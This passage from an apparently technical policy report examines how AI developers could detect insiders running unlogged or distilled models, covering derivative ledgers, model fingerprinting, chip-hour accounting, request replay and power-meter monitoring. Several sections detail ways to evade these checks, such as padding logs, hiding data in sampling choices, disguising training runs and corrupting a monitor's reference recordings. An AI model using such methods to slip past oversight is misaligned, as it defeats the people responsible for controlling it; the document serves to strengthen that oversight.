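How good the student becomes depends partly on how many answers and how much computing power are available for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It also depends on whether the answers include the teacher's written-out reasoning. Anthropic trained students on the output of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site,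 reports that students scored 80.4% when trained on the full reasoning and 71.8% when trained on summaries. Without the students' scores before training, we can't tell how much they improved. OpenAI also found that full reasoning made better students, in coding and defensive security, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026).

Both companies now try to keep full reasoning away from customers. Employees who can read it could train the stronger kind of student.

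### The trace in the teacher's log

Using a distilled student model creates no entry in the teacher's log, but the teacher first had to generate the answers the student was trained on. If every route to the teacher is logged, the log includes the requests for those answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to one outside company, Alibaba, and more than 400,000 over 20 days to another, Xiaomi. In its own research, Anthropic found that a student model can improve substantially with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

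The company's August risk report sets a much lower threshold for a successful distillation attack. According to ai.rud.is, the attacker must collect roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and achieve a real improvement on agentic tests of coding, hacking or biology. At 10,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts come to 100 million tokens. The eight-chip server described earlier could generate them in about 56 hours (444 chip-hours).

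| Activity | Volume | How 10,000 transcripts compares |
|---|---|---|
| One round of the reinforcement learning run described earlier | 8,192 attempts | About 1.2 rounds |
| One Anthropic contractor's average over eleven months | 2,700 exchanges | About four contractors |
| One week at the example gateway | 990,000 requests | 1% |
| Xiaomi's campaign | 400,000 exchanges | 2.5% |
| Alibaba's campaign | 151 million exchanges | 0.007% |

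An alarm set at 10,000 transcripts would go off constantly on research clusters, and an insider could stay below it on the gateway by spreading requests over several accounts and weeks. The log would still contain those requests, but people might not notice them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data that outside distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. That would still leave 1.5 to 15 million exchanges from a campaign as large as Alibaba's. The methods are also poorly suited to catching insiders. Anthropic's classifiers screen for tricks such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, which an employee with permission to read the reasoning wouldn't need.

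The subject of the prompts may not show the risk either. In Anthropic's research, distillation from a frontier model could make a student model better at dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, so a reviewer might see only thousands of harmless programming exercises.

An insider who distils a model may run the training job on the developer's own cluster, which gives the developer an advantage it lacks against foreign competitors. The developer can look for an account that collects many answers to similar prompts and saves them to a file that a training job later reads. If the purpose is unclear, investigators can train a test student model on the same transcripts and measure how much it improves. Anthropic tested its defences in much the same way, by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its production service.

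An insider may not need to send the teacher any new requests. SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, so some of its training data came from other people's use. An insider's easiest source would be the transcripts the developer already keeps. The 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in August are 48,000 times the 10,000 in its definition. O'Shei argues that a model's reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, which is a good reason to log it, but full reasoning is also the best material for training a student. The developer should therefore treat a large export of transcripts as seriously as a request for the weights.

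### A ledger of parents

The model ledger that Rinberg and colleagues proposed lists each checkpoint. To cover derivatives, it also has to record where each one came from. The company's storage would accept a new checkpoint only with an entry containing:

- the new checkpoint's hash
- the hashes of its parents, including an adapter's base and a student's teacher
- the job that made it, with the code, settings and dataset
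- its logging duty, and who approved any reduction

Researchers in a hurry will leave out parent models, so the training software should fill in most of the entry. If a job received the decryption key for checkpoint A, the key broker can already list A as a possible parent. The broker can withhold the key for encrypting the new checkpoint until the entry exists. By default, a new model would inherit the strictest duty that applies to any of its parents.

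| Model | Parents | Logging duty |
|---|---|---|
| A, trained from scratch | None | Every request |
| Four-bit copy of A | A | Every request |
| Adapter for legal work | A | Every request, naming both A and the adapter |
| Student B | A as teacher; a downloadable model for its starting weights | Every request until tests justify less |

Student B appears correctly in the log only if the source of its training data is recorded. Every file of model output therefore needs a label naming the model that produced it, and any job that reads the file must add that model to the list of parents.

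The labels on text are the weakest part of this chain. Somebody can remove them by pasting the answers into a new file or having another model rephrase them, which leaves the training software with a dataset of no known source. The ledger would then list only the downloadable model as B's parent, and B's weights would not reveal the omission.

The chain also breaks if someone can read the weights outside the approved software. A researcher with a readable copy can fine-tune it and write the result to a disk that the company's storage rules don't cover. A model can also be missing from the ledger while still inside the approved software, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the weights in memory and someone could query the new version before saving it. The software should therefore register updated weights before anyone can query them.

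### Recognising an undeclared derivative

If an auditor finds an unregistered model on a research disk and can read its weights, the simplest check is to compare them with those of registered models. A lightly fine-tuned copy has nearly the same weights as its parent, while models trained separately from different random starting points have almost unrelated weights. Someone could defeat a simple comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers, so the auditor would have to match up the units first. Comparing weights can't identify the teacher of a distilled model.

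Other tests only require asking the suspect model questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong. Unrelated models often share correct answers, so a shared unusual mistake is better evidence of a common origin. The method starts with 3,000 questions and keeps 40 on which the original model confidently chooses the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. It also drops questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. It then counts how often the suspect gives the same wrong answers as the original.

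In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10. With 40 random questions, the scores were much closer, at 32 for the fine-tuned version and 21 for the unrelated model.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related by fine-tuning, adapters, merging, quantization or distillation. The method recognised 87.8% of the related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of the unrelated ones. Its AUC was 0.967, meaning a random related pair scored higher than a random unrelated pair 96.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

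Four older methods had AUCs between 0.516 and 0.665 in the same test. One of them compares the next words that two models predict, using independently trained models as a baseline. Its AUC rose to 0.988 when both models received plain text without chatbot formatting. Even then, Stemma caught more related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The older methods seem to depend heavily on how the tester words and formats the questions.

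These results are encouraging, but they leave several doubts for an access log:

- The largest model had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.
- The headline results combine all types of derivative, so 87.8% may overstate how well the test recognises a student from its teacher.
- Nobody in the test tried to evade detection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the public question set could train a model to answer differently, and suggest using private questions.

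False alarms also add up when an auditor tests many models. If ten of 2,000 stored models are undeclared derivatives, the method would correctly flag about nine of them and wrongly flag 20 others. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a match as the only basis for an accusation. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing tests for relying on rules of thumb without statistical guarantees, and proposes a method that provides them. A guaranteed error rate would be useful to an auditor whose finding might lead to someone losing their job.

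A developer can also use records that outsiders lack. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on models retaining stronger traces of examples from late in training. If a suspect model's behaviour reflects the order of the original's training data, it probably comes from the original. The developer can also plant a canary, a random string that it trains the model to memorise, and test whether a suspect model can reproduce it. A canary might not survive distillation, since the student is trained only on the original's answers to chosen prompts.

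*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived if it results from further training or quantization of another model, but not if it was trained independently from scratch. That definition would exclude a distilled model trained from random weights, however much it had learned from its teacher.

All these tests need a suspect model to run on. An insider who keeps a distilled model on a private machine won't submit it for testing, so the auditor still has to search disks and chips for undeclared models.

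### When a derivative stops counting

If the duty to log copies had no limit, it would soon cover thousands of small experimental models, and researchers would reasonably ask for exemptions. As with small checkpoints, the limit should depend on whether the model gives an insider something that a freely downloadable one doesn't.

The company should apply that test to each dangerous ability separately. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 60% on coding and 40% on hacking. A student that scores 50% and 30% could be exempt. A student that scores 45% and 55% has the same average as the downloadable model, but it is much better at hacking, so the company should keep logging it.

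Testers should remove any safeguards and try some further fine-tuning first, because an insider could do both. They also need to allow for chance. On a test with 500 problems, a score of about 70% has a margin of error of roughly four points, so a student that appears two points behind might be ahead. The company should exempt a model only if it is clearly weaker.

The choice of comparison model can decide whether a derivative is exempt from logging. The blog ai.rud.is describes the freely available GLM 5.3 as equal to Mythos 5, but only as an opinion. If that were correct, a company could stop logging most derivatives of Mythos 5. A developer that wants fewer logs has a reason to choose a comparison that favors exemption, so somebody outside the research team should approve the choice. More derivatives will qualify for exemption as downloadable models improve, and the company can review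 the list every few months.

An exempt model should keep its ledger entry even after the company stops logging each request, since keeping the entry takes almost no work. Further training could make the model dangerous again, so any model made from it should be fully logged until that model passes the exemption test itself.

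## Reconciling the log with chip-hours

An undeclared model on a research disk does no harm until somebody runs it, and running it takes chip time. An auditor who can't be sure of finding every copy can look for that time instead, using a method researchers call compute accounting. The auditor subtracts the chip-hours that the logged work should have needed from the chip-hours available, then works out what somebody could have done with the rest.

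Reconciling a log with chip-hours is an idea from research on how states could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes three steps. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors check the registry for accuracy, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The main example of a violation is a large training run, which takes an enormous number of chip-hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also deals with activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. A plot inside an AI company might need only one server, so an access log has to meet a much stricter standard.

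### One day's account

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 10,000 chips that does nothing but inference with one model. It has 240,000 chip-hours available each day. On one particular day the log shows 900 billion tokens. If each chip handles 1,200 tokens a second, the logged work needed

900 billion ÷ 1,200 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 208,000 chip-hours

and about 32,000 remain unexplained. But the auditor is unlikely to know the speed exactly. The table shows what happens if the true figure could be 10% higher or lower. The last column assumes that any hidden work ran as fast as the logged work.

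| Tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours for the logged work | Unexplained chip-hours | Tokens they could have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 231,500 | 8,500 | 33 billion |
| 1,200 | 208,300 | 31,700 | 137 billion |
| 1,320 | 189,400 | 50,600 | 240 billion |

At the upper end, somebody could have run 24 million agent tasks of 10,000 tokens each without an entry in the log. A small group would probably get much less out of the same chips, because they are efficient only when they handle many requests at once. The eight-chip server described earlier produces 500 tokens a second in total. At that speed, 50,600 chip-hours would still produce about 11 billion tokens, enough for more than a million agent tasks in a day.

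An eight-chip server provides 192 chip-hours a day, so even the lower end, 8,500 unexplained chip-hours, could conceal 44 such servers. To detect a single one from the cluster's total, the auditor would have to know the speed to within about 0.1% and account for every other lost hour just as precisely.

Watching for longer doesn't solve this. Random variation averages out over a month, but if the auditor's estimate of the speed is 10% too low, it is 10% too low every day.

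### How fast the chips should have been

Baker and colleagues see no simple way to deduce how much computation a chip is doing. A chip's utilization is the share of its theoretical peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. It can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. One of the options that Baker and colleagues propose is to calculate

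chip-hours explained = operations in the declared work ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, a token takes 200 billion operations, so 1,200 tokens a second take 240 trillion operations a second. On a chip with a peak of 2,400 trillion operations a second, that is a utilization of 10%.

A cautious auditor has to assume the highest utilization the developer could have reached, because a developer with better software than it admits could finish the logged work early and use the spare time in secret. If the auditor assumes 20%, the logged work accounts for only 104,000 chip-hours, and an honest developer that runs at 10% has 136,000 it can't account for. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the utilization that good engineers achieve in practice, and helping honest developers reach it.

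An auditor inside one company can use the key broker's records to see which software image each machine ran, then time the same image on a machine that nobody else is using. Timing it on the production cluster would be less reliable, because hidden work on the same chips would make the logged work look slower than it is.

The average speed also depends on the mix of input and output, because a model reads several times faster than it writes. Suppose a chip can read 1,680 tokens a second or write 336. If the model writes one token for every nine it reads, the average is 1,200 tokens a second. If users start sending longer documents and the written share falls from 10% to 5%, the average rises to 1,400, and 900 billion tokens take only 179,000 chip-hours. An auditor who still used 1,200 would overestimate the chip-hours needed for the logged tokens by almost 30,000. The log should therefore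 count input and output tokens separately.

### What widens the remainder, and how to narrow it

Most unexplained chip time probably has an innocent cause. The table lists the main innocent causes. It also lists undeclared faster software, which can make the unexplained time look smaller than it is.

| Source | Effect on the account | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time | Chips are available but have nothing to do | Measure each server's activity independently |
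| Failed jobs | Chips work for hours and the results are lost | Write the log entry when a job starts, and keep partial output |
| Recomputation | Chips repeat a calculation instead of storing the result, especially in training | Record which settings cause this, and time a sample |
| Changing batch sizes | A chip produces fewer tokens when it handles fewer requests at once | Log the batch size at every step |
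| Undeclared faster software | The logged work takes less time than the auditor thinks | Accept only approved images, and time each one |

An auditor shouldn't take a developer's word for which chips were idle, because someone running a model in secret would report the chips they used as idle too. Power readings can help check whether the chips were idle.

Undeclared faster software is worse for the auditor than the other causes because it produces no unexplained hours to investigate. With speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This often makes the large model 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast, according to Rinberg and colleagues. If the developer doubled its speed but still declared 1,200 tokens a second, the logged work would take 104,000 chip-hours, but the account would show twice that, leaving 104,000 chip-hours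 available for any other use.

Suppose the auditor times the approved image and reduces the uncertainty about its speed from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that independent records confirm 12,000 idle chip-hours and 7,200 lost to failed jobs. The unexplained remainder is now between about 8,200 and 16,600 chip-hours. The upper figure is a third of the earlier one, but it could still conceal 86 servers.

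Accounting for each server separately helps more. If a server was busy all day and has no log entries, all 192 of its chip-hours are unexplained, and no error in the estimated speed could explain them. To avoid this, a plotter would have to spread the hidden work thinly across servers that also do logged work. With a 10% uncertainty, up to about a fifth of each server's time could go unnoticed, so a plotter would need five servers to gain the equivalent of one server. Each of those servers also has to run the approved image for its logged work, which gives the plotter less freedom than a private machine would.

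The account covers only chips the auditor knows about, so the list of chips should come from purchase records and physical counts. Real clusters also train models, so the auditor has to check training runs too. Baker and colleagues suggest picking random pairs of consecutive checkpoints and repeating the training between them to see whether the first checkpoint produces the second.

### Replaying logged requests

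Someone who knows how the log is checked against chip-hours could pad it with work that never happened. To hide one server's day of secret use at 1,200 tokens a second, they would need about 830 million tokens of false entries, or 0.09% of that day's log. A power meter can't detect this, because it can't confirm that the declared work ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) leaves that problem to other methods, including re-execution.

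In a replay, the auditor reruns a logged request to check that the stated model produced the stated answer. This is possible because a model's apparently random choice of words comes from a seed, a number from which software generates a fixed sequence of random-looking values. At each step the model gives every possible token a score. Many systems then add noise generated from the seed and pick the token with the highest total:

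total = score + temperature × noise

The temperature sets how much the noise matters. With the same model, input, temperature and seed, the totals should come out the same.

They don't quite, because of the same small rounding differences that affect reruns of research jobs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model answered the same question 1,000 times with no random noise and gave 80 different answers. Their own method, Token-DiFR, allows for this by measuring how far the logged token fell short of the one the auditor would have picked. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the auditor calculates these totals:

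| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| contract | 2.31 | 0.08 | 2.39 |
| deal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The auditor would pick "agreement". If the log has "contract", the gap is only 0.01 and rounding could explain it. If the log has "deal", the gap is 1.70, so something else probably produced that token. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines running as declared.

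The auditor can check a logged answer without generating it again by running the model over the request and answer together and calculating the model's scores at every position in one pass. This is typically three to five times as fast as generating the answer, and it prevents one harmless mismatch from changing the rest of the replay.

A small random sample is enough to catch regular padding. Using the same formula as for Anthropic's sampled monitoring, Cankaya (2026) calculates in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that replaying 3,200 entries gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false entry if 0.1% are false. For the 0.09% in the example, the chance is about 95%. At 6,000 tokens per entry and the reading speed assumed earlier, the replays would take about three chip-hours.

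Some padding is harder to catch. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could log the same work several times, declare software full of useless calculations that it never performs, or choose requests whose answers are easy to predict without running the model. An auditor can search for duplicates. To catch predictable answers, the auditor can require a compressed sample of the model's activations, which the operator can get only by running the model. But running the model just to read a finished text is enough to produce those activations, so a forger could still claim several times the chip time actually spent. Baker and colleagues think the useless calculations would be the hardest to detect.

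### How well replay works

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million output tokens for each of nine setups per model. When the model ran as declared, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. These tests produced the result mentioned earlier, that Token-DiFR detected a four-bit copy within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting quantized copies matters for the account because a developer that logs the full model but runs a quantized copy saves chip time it could use for something else.

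Smaller changes took more text to detect. When only the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at lower precision, the test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test was also weaker when the auditor's chips differed from the developer's. With different chips, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 for the 30-billion-weight model. An auditor should therefore use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test speculative decoding, which many services use.

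Rinberg and colleagues used replay to measure how much data a compromised server could smuggle out inside its answers. They took 500 prompts from a public collection of real conversations and had four models write up to 500 tokens for each. At each position, they counted the tokens that the auditor's test would accept. Where the test accepts two tokens, the server can hide one bit by choosing between them, but it can hide nothing where the test accepts only one.

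On the 30-billion-weight model, the leakable information came to less than 0.5%, so stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of one. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions, a hundredfold difference that would matter a great deal to the staff who investigate the alarms.

A limit of 0.5% protects well against the theft of two terabytes but much less well against leaked text. An eight-chip server that writes 43 million tokens a day could in principle hide up to about 200,000 tokens in that output, the length of two novels. An insider who controlled the server might use this to send out the results of an unlogged run inside logged answers. The logging software should also choose the seeds. Otherwise the insider could try many seeds until an answer contained the message they wanted to send,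 and every replay would still match.

Replay needs the full text of each sampled request, which a company that has promised customers zero data retention won't have. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company send the auditor only hashes of the requests, and that the auditor pick a few for the company to keep in full. They acknowledge that an operator who learns which requests the auditor has picked might handle those differently. For internal use, a company can keep everything, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of storage at around 0.01% of the cost of running the model.

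### Why replay can't find a missing entry

Replay starts from an entry in the log, so like any other check of recorded entries, it cannot detect unlogged requests. An auditor could match every token of the 1,000 requests that the gateway logged on that Tuesday and learn nothing about the unlogged one on the research machine. Rinberg and colleagues' method assumes complete logging, and they acknowledge that it does not detect an attacker who can send outputs without logging them.

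Replay makes the chip-hour account more trustworthy, because a false entry used to cover the time spent on hidden work now risks being exposed. But replay doesn't show how long a genuine answer took. Speculative decoding can produce answers faster, and in its strictest form the large model keeps only the tokens it would have chosen anyway. The answers can therefore pass a replay while half of the declared chip time goes to something else.

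There is one partial exception. Cankaya found that an auditor can reproduce results bit for bit with ordinary software if they know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is split between chips and how many requests the chip handled at once (the batch size). Adding an unlogged request to a batch can change the rounding in the logged ones. If the log gives a batch size of 32 but the auditor can reproduce the results only with a batch of 33, they have evidence of a missing entry.

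That trace is easy to lose. In Cankaya's tests, some neighbouring batch sizes gave the same results, and the differences disappeared when models read inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers also use software designed to give the same result for any batch size, as DeepSeek does for its V4 models. A company that wants this check would have to avoid such software. Even then, the check works only if the hidden request shares a batch with a logged one, so it would miss a private run on a research machine.

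## Checking power and network traffic from outside the chips

The chip-hour account depends on knowing which chips were busy. Nvidia's chips report their own power draw, temperature and clock speed, but an administrator controls the software that collects these readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn that an operator could invent the readings, or record them during permitted work and play them back while the chips do something else.

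A chip draws current whenever it computes, and a meter clamped around its power cable measures that current without relying on the chip's software. To produce a misleading reading, someone would have to tamper with the meter or change the computation. A device attached to a network cable can also record traffic even if every server's own log is switched off.

The sensors need protection too. Baker and colleagues suggest packaging that reveals tampering, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. As with the log, someone other than the people who run the cluster should control the meters and their readings.

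Researchers published the main experiments between September and November 2026, mostly to help states verify agreements on large training runs.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* examines how much hidden computation a chip could do before its energy use looked wrong. It assumes that the meter is perfect and that the chip really ran the declared work.

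The same number of operations can take very different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, the number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. Within one format, the values being multiplied changed it by a factor of nearly two, partly because zeros switch fewer transistors. An operator can therefore do the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for other work, while the total still looks as if the operator did only the declared work in a more energy-intensive way.

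The total energy used over some period is

*E* = *dD* + *cX* + *O*

*D* is the number of declared operations and *d* the energy each one takes. *X* and *c* are the same for hidden operations, and *O* is overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. The auditor knows only that *d* lies between *d*₁ and *d*₂, and *O* between *O*₁ and *O*₂. The total looks honest as long as

*E* ≤ *d*₂*D* + *O*₂

A cheater keeps the real costs at their lowest, *d*₁ and *O*₁. Putting those into the equation for *E* and rearranging gives the most hidden work that the energy reading allows:

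*X* ≤ [(*d*₂ − *d*₁)*D* + (*O*₂ − *O*₁)] ÷ *c*

Now divide both sides by *M*, the number of operations the chip could do in the period at full speed in the declared format. If *h* is the share of that capacity taken up by declared work, the hidden share is at most *s*·*h* + *b*, where

*s* = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) ÷ *c* and *b* = (*O*₂ − *O*₁) ÷ (*c* × *M*)

This limit rises with *h*, because more declared work provides more cover.

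The hidden work also has to fit into the time that is left. Declared work occupies at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves 1 − *h*. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast, it can reach at most (1 − *h*)·γ of the capacity. Both limits apply, so

hidden share ≤ min[*s*·*h* + *b*, (1 − *h*)·γ]

As *h* grows, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, so the worst case for the auditor is where they meet.

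On the A100, declared work in 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden work in 8-bit numbers took as little as 0.51. The overhead could vary by 41.2 watts. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so γ is 2. For a period of one second:

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

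*b* = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26

The limits meet where 2.14*h* + 0.26 = 2(1 − *h*), which gives *h* ≈ 0.42 and a hidden share of about 1.16. A chip that spends 42% of its capacity on declared work could do hidden work equal to 116% of its full 16-bit capacity without exceeding either limit, so without more information the meter rules out almost no hidden work. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast.

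This calculation may overstate how much work can be hidden, because no real schedule may be able to combine the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work. To test this in practice, the researchers built a schedule that hides work from the meter. An honest run multiplied tables of 16-bit values that take a lot of energy to process, then sat idle for the rest of a ten-second period. A cheating run did the same number of multiplications on values that take less energy, and used the saved energy for 8-bit work. With declared work at 21.6% of capacity, the cheating run hid another 41%, and its energy use stayed within the normal variation of honest runs. The true worst case for this chip therefore lies between 41% and 116%.

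An operator who serves a real model has less freedom to choose which values the chip multiplies, because the model's weights and the users' requests determine them. Swapping in values that take less power to multiply would ruin the answers.

### From one chip to a whole site

The auditor can lower the limit by learning more about the work or by making assumptions about what a cheater would want to run. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it. The last column multiplies the single-chip result by 100,000.

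| Added condition | Hidden share the meter can't rule out | Equivalent at a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor checks the declared number format | 116% | The entire site |
| The auditor reruns the declared work to measure its energy, and knows the chips' clock speed and where they keep the data they are working on | 34% | 34,000 chips |
| The hidden work is real language-model computation | 7.1% | 7,100 chips |
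| The overhead is that of a chip in use, never a cold one | 5.9% | 5,900 chips |

Restricting the hidden work to language models makes a large difference because the 0.51-picojoule figure comes from multiplying zeros, which is useless to a cheater. When the researchers ran part of a real 8-bit language model, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules.

Clock speed is a bigger obstacle. Energy per operation depends on a chip's voltage, which changes with its clock speed, and nobody yet has a practical way to check the clock speed from outside. Without such a check, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at around 100%.

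The extrapolation to a site is rough. The measurements come from A100s, which are several years old, and the researchers offer no formula for many chips together, because an operator could choose how to spread the work among them. The measurements also deal mainly with arithmetic-heavy work, whereas a chip generating text for a few users does relatively little arithmetic and spends much of its energy moving weights out of memory.

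Even allowing for these uncertainties, the site's total energy can't reveal a single hidden copy of the trillion-weight model. One copy needs about eight chips, so finding it would require a detection limit of about 0.008%. The limit is still 5.9%, or 5,900 chips, which could hold more than 700 copies. Most of that 5.9% comes from uncertainty about overhead, but measuring the overhead directly would lower the limit only to 3.0%, or 3,000 chips.

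### A meter on every server

A single server is much easier to find if it has its own meter. In the same tests, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on how recently it had been working. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a fully busy one draws about 370 watts. Eight busy chips therefore use at least 2,200 watts more than eight idle ones. An ordinary meter on the server's power supply would show that difference clearly, though it is only about 0.006% of the power drawn by 100,000 busy chips.

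Server meters would give the chip-hour account an independent record of which machines were idle. A site with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need 12,500 meters. Baker and colleagues note that an operator could fit fewer, such as one per rack, but the errors would be larger.

As with the chip-hour account, a plotter could spread hidden work across servers that also do declared work. If the auditor could reach the 5.9% limit on every server, the plotter would need about 17 servers to gain the capacity of one. At a limit of 41%, two or three would be enough.

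### Recognising work from the current

A probe that takes many readings a second can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier fitted to these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in the data it learned from.

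The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in the chip's power draw when it updates the model's weights, a step that inference doesn't include. The dip occurs because the speed of memory limits this step.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the others, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth disguise scattered small adapter updates among long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule that checks for the dip raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

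This method needs examples of whatever the auditor wants to catch. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained the software only on recordings of the supply current during permitted work. A small model with 168 million weights generated text, read prompts or sat idle on one H200. The software learned what the current looked like during each activity and flagged any five-second window that looked different. An alarm began when the software had flagged three out of five consecutive windows.

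On the test day, Kimpson hid bursts of training inside ordinary text generation by alternating between the two. The bursts lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 that the recording captured in full. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the burst began, and for the rest the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. But one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well, and less than half an hour of the permitted work was text generation. A developer would therefore need much longer tests before installing such monitors across a site.

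Probes could also create a security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals to recover the design and weights of models. Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, so an auditor could use a slower probe, which might reveal less about a model.

### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's monitor depends on recordings made on the operator's own chips. The software uses some of them to learn what permitted work looks like, and others to set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of permitted windows exceed it.

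Some mistakes in these recordings are obvious, but others are hard to notice because they cause no false alarms. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Kimpson next added idle time to the recordings that set the threshold, but not to the ones the software learned from. The software still treated idle time as abnormal, so the threshold rose until idle time no longer caused alarms. The monitor then raised no alarms on permitted work, but it missed all 188 bursts of training.

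An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by training a model while the auditor is recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold was enough to hide one run completely. In that run, training and inference shared the chip as two separate programs, and of the hidden runs, it most resembled permitted work.

An auditor can check the monitor by openly training a model and seeing whether an alarm goes off. The monitor that missed all 188 bursts flagged only 0.17% of open training, so one such check would have exposed it. But the monitor weakened by 90 seconds of training still flagged more than 99% of open training, so it would probably have passed. A useful check therefore has to resemble the hidden use the auditor is worried about.

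### The rhythm of a large training run

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect training from much further away, using one power meter for a whole data centre. When many chips train a model together, they all compute and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The rhythm drifts as machines slow down or heat up, so the detector tracks the changing frequency with a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

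The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated the power readings. The detector recognised at least 96% of five-minute samples of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1% of samples without it. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked well, varying the amount of work greatly from one training step to the next. Its strongest form hid 73% of the five-minute samples, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment with real training, that form needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. A large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth the power without slowing the training, so the auditor should put the meter on the chips' side of any battery.

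The simulated training run normally accounted for 90% of the power used by AI work. The detector still worked when the researchers cut that share to 20%, which would be about 20,000 chips at a 100,000-chip site. They treated smaller training and fine-tuning runs as normal background activity, so the detector isn't designed to find them.

### Why hidden inference is harder

Both the current monitor and the site meter were tested on hidden training, but an insider who wants help with a plan can use an existing model, which requires only inference.

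In the site simulation, inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times, so more inference would add to the total without creating a rhythm to detect. If the permitted work includes text generation, the monitor that measures electrical current has learned to accept the pattern it produces, and a secret conversation with the same model should produce much the same pattern. None of these experiments tested hidden inference that resembles declared inference, and there is little reason to expect either detector to find it.

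Detecting training is still useful for an access log because a model trained outside the encryption system has no entry at the key broker. The site meter might reveal a large training run outside that system, and probes on individual chips might reveal a smaller one, such as a fine-tuning job that produces an unregistered copy.

An auditor might also use the current to find text generation on a machine that the log lists as idle or training, by comparing the current with the log minute by minute. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt reading, so even two stages of inference with one model look different in the current. The comparison seems promising, but Kimpson did not test it.

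### Hashing the traffic that leaves the site

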